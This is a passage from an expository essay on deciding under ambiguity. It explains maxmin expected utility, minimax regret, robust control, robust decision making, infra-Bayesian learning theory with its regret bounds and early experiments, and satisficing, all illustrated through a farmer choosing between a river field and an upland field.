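In 1950, the statistician Abraham Wald proposed that someone without a prior should choose the act whose worst result is least bad. If the results are simply the prizes, his rule can't explain the choices from the urn, since all four bets might pay nothing. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a paper they published in a journal in 1989, applied the idea to expected values instead. Their agent has a credal set C of probability distributions, and she values an act by its lowest expected utility over that set:

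V(*a*) = min Σ P(*s*) · u(*a*, *s*), where the minimum is over all P in C

She then chooses the act with the highest V, which is why economists call this the maxmin rule. If her set contains every distribution the urn allows, the bet on red is worth a 1/3 chance of winning and the bet on black is worth 0. The bet on black or yellow is worth 2/3, and the bet on red or yellow is worth 1/3. The rule therefore produces both common choices.

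Gilboa and Schmeidler also proved which preferences fit the formula. Most of their axioms are standard, but they weaken independence, their framework's version of the sure-thing principle. Independence requires that if she prefers act *f* to act *g*, she also prefers a mixture of *f* and any third act *h* to the same mixture of *g* and *h*. They keep this requirement only for acts *h* that have the same outcome in every state. They also add an axiom of uncertainty aversion, which requires that if she is indifferent between two acts, she likes a mixture of them at least as much as either one.

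Both changes are meant to allow for hedging. Someone might be indifferent between betting on black and betting on yellow, since either colour might be missing from the urn. If she tosses a coin to decide between them, she wins with probability 1/3 whatever the urn contains, so she may well prefer the coin toss to either bet. Independence forbids this preference. The coin toss is a mixture of the two bets, and because she is indifferent between them, independence requires her to like it no more than a mixture of yellow with itself, which is just a bet on yellow.

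Suppose the farmer's evidence allows any probability of a release from 0.2 to 0.6. The low field's expected value then lies between 4 and 8, while the high field is worth 6 at any of these probabilities, so she plants the high field. A Bayesian with a credence of 0.6 would do the same. But the Bayesian would pay up to 0.6 for a ticket that pays 1 if water comes, while the maxmin farmer would pay only up to 0.2, because the worst case for the ticket is the lowest probability of a release.

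The rule is less conservative than Wald's. If her range stopped at 0.3, the low field would be worth at least 7, and she would plant it despite the chance of losing the whole crop.

### Regret

Savage suggested another cautious rule, called minimax regret. Regret is the difference between what an agent got and what it would have got from the best available choice. The rule selects the act whose largest possible regret is smallest.

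| | Regret if no release | Regret if release | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low field | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| High field | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The farmer again plants the high field, but for a different reason. The maxmin rule counts only how badly things might go, whereas the regret rule also counts missed opportunities. If the low field yielded 13 in a dry season, planting the high field could leave her with 7 less than she might have had, and the regret rule would have her plant the low field. The maxmin rule would still have her plant the high field, because the chance of a wet season could be as high as 0.6, which would make the low field worth only 5.2.

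A drawback of minimizing the largest regret is that adding an option the farmer would reject can change her choice among the others. Suppose she could also borrow money and plant a more delicate crop by the river, which would bring in 13 in a dry season and lose her 5 in a wet one. Its largest regret is 11, so she would never choose it. But it raises the best possible result in a dry season from 10 to 13, which raises the high field's largest regret from 4 to 7. The low field's largest regret is still 6, so she switches from the high field to the low one. The maxmin rule can't produce this reversal because it ranks each act only by that act's own worst result.

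### Doubting one's own model

An agent often has one model that she thinks is roughly right and needs a way to allow for its errors. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted one from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with how to steer systems. In *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004) describe an agent who also considers other models that limited data could hardly distinguish from her own. She imagines a malevolent opponent who picks whichever model is worst for her. The opponent is only a device for finding where her plan is fragile, and she need not believe that the world is hostile to use it.

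If *q* is the reference model and *m* is any alternative, the agent values an act by

V(*a*) = min [ Σ *m*(*s*) · u(*a*, *s*) + λ · D(*m* ‖ *q*) ], where the minimum is over all *m*

The first term is the act's expected utility under the alternative model. The second is a penalty based on relative entropy, the same measure of distance that appears in Berk's theorem. The opponent minimises the total, so he moves away from *q* only while this lowers the agent's expected utility by more than it raises the penalty. The parameter λ sets how heavily distance is penalised. When λ is very large, he stays close to *q* and the agent maximises expected utility almost as a Bayesian would. As λ falls towards zero, the penalty nearly disappears and she ends up valuing each act by the worst outcome to which *q* gives any chance.

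Suppose the farmer's best model gives a release a probability of 0.3. If she trusts the model completely, the low field is worth 7. The high field is worth 6 whatever λ is, because no change in the odds of a release can hurt her there.

| λ | Probability of release the opponent picks | Value of low field | Field she plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.32 | 6.89 | Low |
| 20 | 0.41 | 6.44 | Low |
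| 10 | 0.54 | 5.84 | High |
| 5 | 0.76 | 4.65 | High |

She changes fields when λ is about 11.5, a number that is hard to interpret by itself. A second version is easier to interpret because it replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on the opponent's distance. This is the maxmin rule again, with a credal set containing every model within the limit. In the farmer's case, any limit above about 0.023 admits probabilities over 0.4, so she chooses the high field. She can judge whether this limit is reasonable by checking how well her records would distinguish 0.3 from 0.4. If the true rate were 0.4, twenty seasons of records would typically multiply the odds in its favour by only about 1.6. She can hardly rule out 0.4 on that basis, so the high field seems a reasonable choice.

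In *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020) extended the method to an agent who has several models and fears that all of them are wrong. Her opponent's penalty depends on his distance from the nearest model on her list. They show that the maxmin rule is the special case in which λ is infinite, so a maxmin agent worries about which of her models is right but assumes that one of them is. If the farmer's models cover every rate from 0.2 to 0.6, for example, the maxmin rule values the low field at 4. With λ at 10, its value falls to about 2.9, because the opponent can also choose rates above 0.6, at a penalty.

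But robust control protects much less against outcomes missing from the reference model than against wrong probabilities. Relative entropy becomes infinite when *m* gives some probability to an event that *q* rules out, so the penalty limits the opponent to changing the probabilities of events that *q* already allows. If the farmer's reference model leaves out the possibility that the spring in the high field dries up, the penalty will never lead her to consider it.

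### Planning for many futures

Public planners often face dozens of uncertain quantities and have no agreed model of how those quantities interact. Researchers associated with the RAND Corporation developed a method for such cases called robust decision making. Planners start with a proposed plan, instead of making a forecast and looking for the best plan given that forecast, and simulate how the plan would perform under many combinations of assumptions. They decide what would count as failure, search the results for a simple description of the conditions in which the plan fails, revise the plan to deal with those conditions, and test it again. They usually look for a plan that does acceptably well under nearly all the combinations, which is a looser standard than having the best worst case.

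David Groves, Robert Lempert and colleagues have applied the method to water planning under climate change in southern California's Inland Empire. A water agency might find that its plan fails only in simulated futures where rainfall drops and imported water runs short at the same time. It could then look for measures that help when both happen, such as storing more groundwater in wet years, and test the revised plan on the same futures.

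The share of simulated futures in which a plan fails depends on which futures the researchers chose to simulate, so it isn't the probability that the plan will fail. A plan that succeeds in simulations may also fail in practice. But the simulations do give planners a short description of the circumstances that would hurt them, which they can discuss and watch for without first agreeing on how likely those circumstances are. The farmer could similarly work out that the low field disappoints her only if releases come in more than four seasons out of ten, and then ask the operator whether to expect them that often.

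### Choosing the range

The most obvious objection to all these methods is that someone has to choose the credal set. If the farmer's range ends at 0.39, the low field is worth at least 6.1 and she plants it. If it ends at 0.41, she plants the high field. Credal sets were meant to keep her choice from depending on a difference between 0.35 and 0.45 that her evidence doesn't support, but now it depends on a difference in the endpoint that her evidence may not support either. Widening the range to be safe doesn't help much. If it runs from 0 to 1, she is using Wald's rule again and will turn down almost anything that could conceivably go wrong.

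Hansen and colleagues ask how to specify the set and offer robust control as an answer, since it builds the whole set from one model and one number. They also point out that Savage's theory doesn't explain where a Bayesian gets her single prior. This is a fair reply to a Bayesian, because both sides need judgment that their theories don't supply, but it doesn't show that the judgment is any easier for a set. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem doesn't help either, because it recovers the set from preferences the agent already has, and the farmer wants to know which preferences to have.

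I think the best defence of using a range is that its width can at least reflect the amount of evidence behind it. Eighty seasons of records would justify a narrow range and two seasons a wide one, even if the average were the same in both. A Bayesian's single number for this season can't reflect that difference, though her credences about the underlying rate can.

### What caution costs

A cautious farmer also gives up a good deal if her fears are wrong. If the true rate of release is 0.2, the low field yields an average of 8 a season, so she loses an average of 2 a season by staying uphill.

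One reply is to make the degree of caution adjustable. *α*-maxmin does this by giving an act's worst expected value a weight of α and its best a weight of 1 − α. *Dynamic Asset Pricing with α-MEU Model* (2025) describes it as one of the most common models of mixed attitudes to ambiguity. With a range from 0.2 to 0.6, the low field is worth 8 − 4α, so the farmer plants it if α is below one half. Dembo and colleagues found that the values of α that best fitted their subjects clustered just above one half, so a typical subject would slightly prefer to plant the high field.

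Ellsberg's own rule replaces the best case with a best estimate. It gives weight ρ to the act's expected value under the agent's most plausible distribution, and weight 1 − ρ to its worst expected value. If the farmer's best estimate is 0.3, the low field is worth 7ρ + 4(1 − ρ), and she should plant it if ρ, her confidence in that estimate, is more than two thirds. Both rules can recover the gains lost through strict caution, but each requires someone to choose another number.

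Another reply is that the gains aren't worth the danger, because one lost crop could ruin her. This is often true, but a Bayesian can agree with it. Suppose a season with no harvest has a utility of −10 instead of 0. The low field is then worth 10 − 20*p*, and a Bayesian would plant it only if *p* were below 0.2. Her caution would come entirely from how much she minds starving. Stories about ruin therefore support the maxmin rule less than they seem to. The distinctive case for the rule has to rest on examples like the urn, where the prizes are the same and only people's knowledge of the odds differs.

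### Plans that change when news arrives

The objection I find hardest to answer concerns what happens when an agent with a credal set learns something. Suppose such an agent can choose between betting on black or yellow and betting on red or yellow. Following the maxmin rule, she plans to bet on black or yellow, which has a known 2/3 chance of winning. Before she commits, the experimenter draws the ball and offers to tell her whether it is yellow.

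If it is yellow, both bets win and her choice doesn't matter. If it isn't, she applies Bayes' rule to every distribution in her set. The probability of red now lies between 1/3 and 1, and the probability of black between 0 and 2/3. The worst case for red is better than the worst case for black, so she switches to the bet on red or yellow. She can foresee that, whatever she learns, she will end up either indifferent or wanting to abandon her plan.

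Judged from the start, the switch is bad because it leaves her with a bet whose chance of winning might be as low as 1/3. So she would pay up to a third of the prize not to hear the news. A Bayesian would never pay to avoid free information that she can use as she likes, because she can ignore it, and if it changes her choice, she expects the new choice to be better.

The economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed enlarging the credal set in advance. Their larger, "rectangular" set combines every probability she allows for the news with every probability she might hold after hearing it. This makes her plans consistent, but in the urn example the set must now include distributions in which red has a probability of 1/9 and others in which it is certain, although she knows that exactly a third of the balls are red. The lowest probability of black or yellow falls to zero, so she prefers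 red or yellow from the beginning. Her plan no longer changes, because she no longer makes the choice that the theory was meant to explain.

*Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) examines a similar problem in statistics. Choosing by the worst case after seeing the data is equivalent to planning beforehand with an enlarged set of beliefs, so it matters whether the enlargement preserves the agent's original ranking of acts that don't depend on the data. In the urn example, the enlargement changes that ranking. *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification* (Hansen and Sargent, 2022) adds that when the agent also fears that all her models are wrong, Epstein and Schneider's procedure can produce a degenerate decision problem.

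Hansen and colleagues take another route, and claim that their rules are "dynamically consistent in a useful sense". In the version with a limit on distance, each time news arrives the agent plans against what remains of the imagined opponent's original allowance, so choosing step by step gives the same decisions as choosing a complete plan at the start. The consistency comes from making her later fears depend on her original plan, and a critic could fairly ask why dangers that no longer exist should affect what she fears now.

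She could also choose a complete plan at the outset and stick to it. In the urn example, she would still bet on black after hearing that the ball isn't yellow. The news would then do her no harm, and she would have no reason to pay to avoid it. But she would be taking a bet that she ranks lower given her updated beliefs, so she would need a reason to keep trusting the plan. The reason might be that the plan was made for all the cases together, including the one in which the ball was yellow. Anyone building a theory of learning with sets of distributions has to decide whether to accept that reason, because the agents in such a theory receive news at every step.

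## Learn the predictable part and assume nothing about the rest

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning with sets of distributions, in which an agent makes one plan to cover every case and keeps to it. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who work on the mathematics of AI alignment, developed it for agents whose hypotheses cannot include the true world. Such an agent learns whatever it can predict and plans for the worst case in everything else. For example, the farmer might learn that the operator never releases water two years in a row, and assume nothing about how he picks the years. Kosoy and Appel now recommend that newcomers read *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, by Brittany Gelb, instead of the 2020 posts in which they introduced the theory, because the notation in those posts is obsolete.

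### Certain that the world is simple

A Bayesian program can only use hypotheses that it has the computing power to evaluate. The probabilities it assigns them add up to 1, leaving none for the possibility that the world is too complex for it to compute. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research, Kosoy called this "a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity". Spreading the probability over more hypotheses doesn't help, because the program can usually compute their average too.

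Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, shows what can go wrong when a learner assumes that a coin's flips are independent and have a fixed bias. She starts by treating every bias as equally likely, so after *h* heads in *n* flips she gives heads a probability of (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If the coin strictly alternates, her estimate settles on one half, which misses the pattern but is the best her hypotheses allow. But the coin might instead give one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, with each run doubling in length. At the end of each run, she gives a probability of about 2/3 to the side that has just come up, which will not appear at all in the next run. Her predictions swing between 1/3 and 2/3 forever, and she is wrong for longer each time. No single bias is right, but she could learn that the proportion of heads ends up between a third and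 two thirds.

Learning can lead a player in a game to act in ways her opponent has not allowed for. Kosoy and Pathak (2026) point out in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* that a strategy that learns to do well against everything in a certain set may not itself belong to that set.

### Hypotheses that leave things open

Suppose an agent watches an endless sequence of bits. Every even-numbered bit is 0, and the odd-numbered bits follow no rule that the agent could compute. A Bayesian has to assign probabilities to the odd bits too, for example by treating each as a fair coin toss. An infra-Bayesian can use a hypothesis that covers only the even bits, which is the set of all probability distributions over sequences in which the even bits are certain to be 0. One distribution treats the odd bits as fair coin tosses, another makes them all 1, and others make them follow uncomputable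 rules. The infra-Bayesian assigns no probabilities to which of these distributions is right.

A credal set is a set of probability distributions used as one hypothesis among many. It must be convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. For example, the set of distributions in which every even-numbered bit is 0 is convex, because tossing a coin to choose between two of them still makes every even-numbered bit 0.

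When the agent's actions matter, a hypothesis M assigns to each action *a* a set M(*a*) of distributions over what the agent might observe. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) applies the maxmin rule to these sets, so an action is worth its lowest expected reward over M(*a*). The imagined opponent can pick a different distribution from the set each round, using the whole history. In one of the paper's examples, fixed probabilities are a fairly good description of a household robot's own movements and the objects it handles, but the robot has only a set of possibilities for how the people in the house will behave, partly because they may react to what it has done before.

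Suppose the agent watching the bits can either bet on each one, winning 1 if it is right and losing 1 if it is wrong, or pass. It earns 1 on every even bit by betting on 0. On the odd bits, no bet is worth more than 0 to it, because for any bet the set contains a distribution under which the expected winnings are 0 or less. A Bayesian who treated the odd bits as fair coin flips would do equally well at these odds, but would start betting on those bits if someone offered slightly better odds.

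Gelb shows why that can be a mistake. Omega, a superb predictor, has two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer, and will ask Bob one of them. Bob can decline to bet, or he can answer and win 1.10 if he is right or lose 1 if he is wrong. As a Bayesian, he expects to be right half the time and gain 0.05 on average, so he bets. But Omega picks a question he will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob wins only if he would get both questions right, which has a one in four chance, so he loses 0.475 on average.

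Bob can't easily learn to decline the bets. As long as he believes that his answer has no effect on the truth or on Omega's choice, he must give either "yes" or "no" at least a 50% chance of being right, whatever else he believes about Omega. One of the two bets will therefore always look profitable to him. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, uses a set of probability distributions that covers every way Omega's choice might depend on the true answers. For each way she could bet, the set contains a distribution under which she loses on average, so she declines.

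### Keeping account of what did not happen

Ordinary conditioning can lead a maxmin agent to abandon a good plan when she learns something new, as happened with Ellsberg's urn. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (Appel, writing as Diffractor, 2020) uses a small example to show what information an update rule has to keep. An agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". She is in one of two environments and has no credences about which. In Copy, she gets 1 for naming the side the coin shows and 0 otherwise. In Reverse Heads, she gets 0.5 if the coin shows tails, whatever she says. If it shows heads, she gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for "heads".

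| Plan | Average in Copy | Average in Reverse Heads | Worst average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Name the side the coin shows | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If she can't randomise, her best plan is always to say "tails". Suppose the coin then lands heads. Heads was equally likely in both environments, so ordinary conditioning rules out neither. Saying "heads" would now earn 1 in Copy and 0 in Reverse Heads, while saying "tails" would earn 0 in Copy and 1 in Reverse Heads. The worst case is 0 either way, so she no longer has a reason to follow the plan.

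For each environment, the infra-Bayesian rule records what her plan would have earned had the coin landed tails, multiplied by the probability of tails. This amount is 0.5 in Copy and 0.25 in Reverse Heads. Adding it makes "heads" worth 1 in Copy and 0.25 in Reverse Heads, and "tails" worth 0.5 in Copy and 0.75 in Reverse Heads. The worst case is again better for "tails" (0.5) than for "heads" (0.25), so she says "tails".

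In general, each member of the agent's set is a pair (*m*, *b*), where *m* is a probability distribution multiplied by some weight and *b* is a constant. The pair values a plan at its expected reward under *m*, plus *b*. When the agent learns that an event L has happened, she changes every pair as follows:

(*m*, *b*) → (*m* restricted to L, *b* + the plan's expected reward under *m* where L fails)

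She then rescales the set so that a guaranteed reward of 1 is again worth 1 and a guaranteed reward of 0 is worth 0. If the set originally contained only one distribution, the constant doesn't affect her choices and the rule reduces to Bayes' rule.

The rule also works for the urn. Let *y* be the proportion of yellow balls, which can be anywhere from 0 to 2/3. Both bets would have won on yellow, so when the agent hears that the ball is not yellow, she adds *y* to the value of each. Black or yellow is then worth (2/3 − *y*) + *y* = 2/3 whatever *y* is, while red or yellow is worth 1/3 + *y*, which may be as little as 1/3. She therefore keeps her original bet on black or yellow and has no reason to pay to avoid the news.

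This will not satisfy a critic who thinks a yellow ball should stop counting once the agent knows she didn't draw one. The consistency also has a drawback, because what the agent believes after an update depends on her rewards and on what she planned to do in cases that never arose. Two infra-Bayesians with the same prior and the same evidence may end up with different sets if they want different things, whereas two Bayesians would end up with the same credences.

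### Pessimism within a hypothesis, optimism between hypotheses

An agent needs several hypotheses to learn. With only one, it would just follow the maxmin rule. Suppose the farmer has two. The first is that the probability *p* of a release is at most 0.3 in every season, whatever has happened before, and that the operator may do as he likes within that limit. If this is true, the low field is worth at least 7. The second hypothesis places no limit on the operator, so the most she can be sure of is the 6 from the high field. She assumes the worst under each hypothesis and acts on the one that has the better worst case. So she plants the low field, and returns to the high field if the record refutes the first hypothesis.

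She needs a rule for when to give up the hypothesis. If it is true, she should expect at most 0.3*n* releases in *n* seasons. She should abandon it once the number of releases passes 0.3*n* + 1.4√*n*, about three standard deviations above that figure. (Because she checks the record every season, a careful statistician would slowly raise the 1.4 as *n* grows.) As long as the record stays within that limit, she has had at least 0.7*n* − 1.4√*n* dry seasons and harvested at least 7*n* − 14√*n*, so her average harvest is at most 14/√*n* below the 7 she hoped for. This holds however the operator chose his seasons, even if he was trying to fool her.

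If the hypothesis is false, her total expected loss is at most about 50 for any fixed rate. At a true rate of 0.45, she would typically need 87 seasons to find out, but she would lose only 0.5 a season compared with the high field, or about 44 in all. At a rate of 0.9, she would lose 5 a season but find out in five or six. The Bayesian who had only 0.1 and 0.9 on her list stayed by the river for ever when the true rate was 0.45. This farmer eventually leaves because she tests her hypothesis against the record itself and falls back on one that assumes nothing about the operator.

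Optimism of this kind is standard in the study of bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among slot-machine arms with unknown payouts. Kosoy (2024) explains why in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*. Either the optimistic estimate is accurate and the agent is in the best case, or the agent gets information that substantially narrows the estimate, which can't happen very often. The farmer could also test her hypothesis from uphill, but without optimism a learner that sees only the results of its own actions might never try the better option.

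Some disasters also make no difference to the choice. If the dam bursts and ruins both fields, each is worth 0, so a separate hypothesis that it will burst gives the farmer no reason to prefer either field. But if she allowed for a burst within every hypothesis, neither field would have any guaranteed value, and she couldn't use the theory to choose between them.

### What a regret bound says

Regret, in this theory, is the gap between what the agent earns and what it could have guaranteed itself by knowing the true hypothesis from the start:

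R(T) = T · V* − expected total reward over T rounds

Here V* is the highest value of any action under the true hypothesis. A regret bound is a theorem that R(T) stays below some limit whichever hypothesis is true and whatever the opponent does within that hypothesis. If the limit grows like √T, the average shortfall shrinks like 1/√T, which can be slow. The farmer's average shortfall could be as much as 1.4 a season over a hundred seasons, and bringing that limit down to 0.14 would take ten thousand seasons.

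The standard is modest because a learner can meet it without doing as well as the best action in hindsight, which is a more common standard when an environment may be hostile. Appel and Kosoy explain why they don't ask for more by citing a result that, in some problems with many steps, a learner's regret against that action must grow exponentially with the number of steps.

But V* is a lower bound, and several hypotheses can be true at once. If the operator releases water one season in ten, the farmer's hypothesis that *p* is at most 0.3 is true, and so is the hypothesis that *p* is at most 0.1, under which the low field is worth at least 9. Appel and Kosoy point out that an agent with low regret on every hypothesis will earn at least about as much as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees.

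A hypothesis can therefore be useful even if it leaves most of the operator's behaviour unpredicted. Suppose he never releases water in odd-numbered years and does as he pleases in the others. The farmer could plant the low field in odd years and the high field in even ones, and average 8 a season. She needs a hypothesis only about the odd years. Without it, if he releases water every even year, she will probably end up planting the high field every year and earning 6 a season.

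Kosoy proved an upper bound on regret for a family of problems in which the opponent's options depend linearly on the agent's choice. Kosoy and Pathak report that this bound grows like √T, where T is the number of rounds, and no learner can do substantially better. Appel and Kosoy extended the theory to a much wider class of problems, including ones with many steps in each round, and improved the linear family's bound in its dependence on the number of parameters. However, their algorithm needs too much computing time to be practical, which is a drawback because the theory is meant for agents smaller than their world.

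Kosoy and Pathak found a special case that a fast algorithm can handle. The agent knows that the average outcome of each action satisfies some linear equations, but doesn't know which ones. A simplified version of the algorithm keeps a region of outcomes that it treats as possible. It picks the action whose worst outcome in that region is best, repeats it many times and averages the results. If the average falls outside the region, the algorithm enlarges the region to include it. The agent never has to learn about outcomes that the opponent could bring about but never does. The full version achieves √T regret, apart from logarithmic factors, and its running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem. But several small generalisations of the problem are NP-hard, so they almost certainly have no fast algorithm.

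### The first experiments

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) present what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian agent. It handles only problems in which nothing carries over from one round to the next. They first gave it a single distribution and compared it with an ordinary Bayesian agent on four bandit problems. The two agents behaved identically, as the theory predicts.

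In the next test, one arm paid out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Both probabilities could change at every step, by a mechanism unknown to the agent. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second arm, which pays at least 0.4 on average. It could lose at most 0.3 a round compared with the better arm, while an agent that always pulled the first arm could lose 0.5. But the Bayesian agents in the comparison were each certain of one extreme combination of probabilities. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also have pulled the second arm. They add that their agent would never switch, even if the first arm kept paying more. It has nothing to learn because a single hypothesis contains all the possibilities.

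They also tested the agent on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts a prize of 10 in a closed box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone and leave a second prize of 1. The agent followed the best policy, taking only the closed box when the predictor was right more than 55 per cent of the time. But it knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so this tested whether it could evaluate whole policies, not how it copes with ignorance.

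The last experiment comes closest to the farmer's problem. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. A risky world differs from a safe one only in that the better arm also has a small chance of losing the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned ordinary probabilities to which arm was better, but none to whether the world was risky. Aryal and colleagues compared it with a greedy Bayesian agent, which always takes the action with the highest expected reward, and with Thompson sampling, which draws a hypothesis at random according to the agent's credences and acts as if it were true.

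| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Starting credence in risk | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 0.99 | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 0.99 | 7.5% | 28.8 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 65% | 609.6 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 64.5% | 595.2 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 1.5% | 0.4 |
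| 1% | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 1.5% | 1.6 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than Bayesians who were almost sure that a dangerous world was safe, but no better than a greedy Bayesian with an accurate prior. The gap between 0.99 and 0.01 is about as large as a mistaken prior can produce. The regrets imply that each pull of the trapped arm lost about 9.6 on average, which puts the chance of catastrophe at about 1 per cent a pull. At that rate, a Bayesian who knew which arm gave a reward more often would avoid it if her credence in a risky world were above 4 per cent. Someone who had no idea whether the world was risky would be unlikely to start lower than that. The paper's title is therefore true of the Bayesians tested, but an undecided Bayesian would have been a fairer comparison.

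In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was about a hundred times the greedy Bayesian's. Its median of 39.6 equals the loss from pulling the worse arm 99 times, so it seems to have hardly ever tried the better one. Aryal and colleagues present this as a drawback of not assigning a probability to danger. They also note that their agents' regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so the experiments do not show the kind of learning that the √T theorems describe.

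### Whether the pessimism costs too much

Ngo wrote in his 2026 essay that treating the parts one can't model as fully adversarial seems "extremely costly", and that he roughly understood infra-Bayesianism to do this. A commenter, apparently Kosoy, called the thought confused and replied that an infra-Bayesian learner favours optimistic hypotheses, so the region it leaves unmodelled keeps shrinking until it can shrink no further. What remains is arguably adversarial, because otherwise some simple policy could exploit it. Such a policy would usually depend on some structure in the region, which the learner could add to its hypothesis to shrink the region again.

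The reply is right about the theory. Ngo's description would fit a farmer who put every possible rate of release into one set, because she would stay uphill forever, but a farmer with several hypotheses tries the low field first. "Shrinking" is a slightly misleading word for how she learns. Kosoy and Pathak's algorithm begins with a small region and enlarges it only when the results require it, so the agent starts out bold and becomes cautious only as its experience requires.

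That boldness is safe only if the agent can recover from its mistakes. In a bandit problem each round starts afresh, so a bad result loses only one round's reward. But a farmer who starves after one flood can't revise her hypothesis. The trapped arm poses a similar problem. An agent has to pull it many times to find out that it is safe, and may lose 1,000 if it isn't. Aryal and colleagues' agent avoided this by keeping both kinds of world in one hypothesis, but did worse in the safe ones as a result. So Ngo's complaint still applies where mistakes are very harmful.

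The odd bits could also be impossible for any simple policy to exploit without being adversarial. They might come from a good encryption program, whose output no simple policy could predict, even though nobody is using it against the agent. For someone betting on the bits, this makes no practical difference, because there is nothing to gain from them either way.

A learner can lose out by giving up before finding a simple policy that works. Suppose the operator would stop all releases for good once the farmer had planted the low field ten years in a row, because he would then know that she depended on it. Planting there every year would eventually earn her 10 a season. But under her rule, she would leave after the fifth flood in a row and never find out that the releases would have stopped.

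The reply's answer is that "this policy earns at least this much" is itself an infra-Bayesian hypothesis. She could add "plant low every year and average nearly 10 in the long run" to her list and allow it enough time. But there are over a million policies even among fixed schedules that name a field for each of twenty seasons. Kosoy and Pathak call the situation "hopeless" for a learner that competes with the best of a large class of policies and assumes nothing about how actions lead to rewards, because such a learner's regret grows with the square root of the number of policies. The argument therefore depends on the commenter's expectation that useful policies usually rest on some simpler structure. This is plausible for dams and seasons, but it is a claim about the world that the theorems do not establish. The hardness results also show that a learner may be unable to use such structure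 in a reasonable time even when it exists.

Another commenter suggested keeping infra-Bayesian beliefs but dropping the pessimistic rule for choosing, since the paranoia comes from the rule. A farmer who has learned only that *p* is at most 0.3 could then choose by a mixture of the worst and best cases, or by her best estimate. This is easy enough for a single decision with a plain set of probabilities, but beliefs and choices are harder to separate in the full theory. The update rule carries forward the rewards of a plan. Aryal and colleagues' program saves memory by discarding every member of the set that could never be the worst case, but a less pessimistic rule might need some of those members. The regret bounds also measure success against the worst-case value, so anyone who changed the rule would have to prove new bounds.

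## Use simple rules and correct errors by feedback

Each method so far requires the farmer to assume something about the operator, even if only a range for the probability that he will release water. Most people run farms and households without such explicit assumptions. They follow rules too simple to need a model, or they act, look at the result and adjust. Economists and psychologists study the simple rules, and engineers study adjustment by feedback. Both approaches suit an agent that can't describe what it is dealing with.

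### Good enough

Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) criticised the "economic man" of traditional theory, who knows nearly everything relevant about his surroundings, has stable preferences and can calculate which action would give him the most. Simon thought people have too little information, computing ability and time to choose this way. He proposed that they set an aspiration level, which divides satisfactory results from unsatisfactory ones, and search until they find an option that reaches it. This is called satisficing. *Consideration of the origin of Herbert Simon's theory of "satisficing"* (Brown, 2004) traces the idea to Simon's 1947 book *Administrative Behavior*.

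One of Simon's examples is a man selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Simon pointed out that offers often come one at a time, and the seller has to accept or refuse each before he sees the next. This was his answer to an objection an economist might raise, that a rational seller would rather have $25,000 than $16,000, though both are satisfactory.

Suppose, for example, that each offer is equally likely to be anything from $10,000 to $20,000, and that each costs the seller $200 in delay. If he takes the first offer of $15,000 or more, he waits for two offers on average, sells for an average of $17,500, and keeps $17,100 after the cost of delay. The best possible rule is to hold out for at least $18,000. He then waits for five offers on average, sells for an average of $19,000, and keeps $18,000. The satisficing seller keeps 5 per cent less, but he doesn't need to know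 the range of offers, as he would to calculate the best threshold.

The seller does much worse if the market falls and nobody will pay more than $14,000, because he then waits forever. Simon's remedy was to lower the aspiration level when satisfactory options prove hard to find and raise it when they prove easy to find. Satisficing then corrects itself by its results, and a seller can use it without working out why the offers are low.

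A farmer who can live on a crop worth 5 would plant the high field and stop thinking about the dam. She could choose the same field by the maxmin rule, but she would first have to settle on a range of probabilities. If she needs 8, the high field yields too little and the low field may too, so the only guidance she gets from satisficing is to keep looking.

### When less information predicts better

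Simon treats simple rules as a concession to human limits. *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) argues that a rule that leaves out information can be more accurate than one that includes it, even for someone who has no need to save effort. *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma* (Brighton and Gigerenzer, 2012) likewise rejects the usual view that simple rules save effort but are less accurate.

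Their explanation comes from statistics. Imagine giving a prediction rule many different samples from the same source. The average squared error of its predictions has three parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the distance between the rule's average prediction and the truth. Variance measures how much its predictions change from one sample to another. Noise is random variation that no rule could predict. A flexible rule usually has little bias because it can fit almost any pattern, but it also fits the random quirks of its sample. Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrate this by fitting polynomials of increasing degree to a set of data. Adding terms always brings the curve closer to the data used to fit it, but beyond some point it makes predictions of new data worse.

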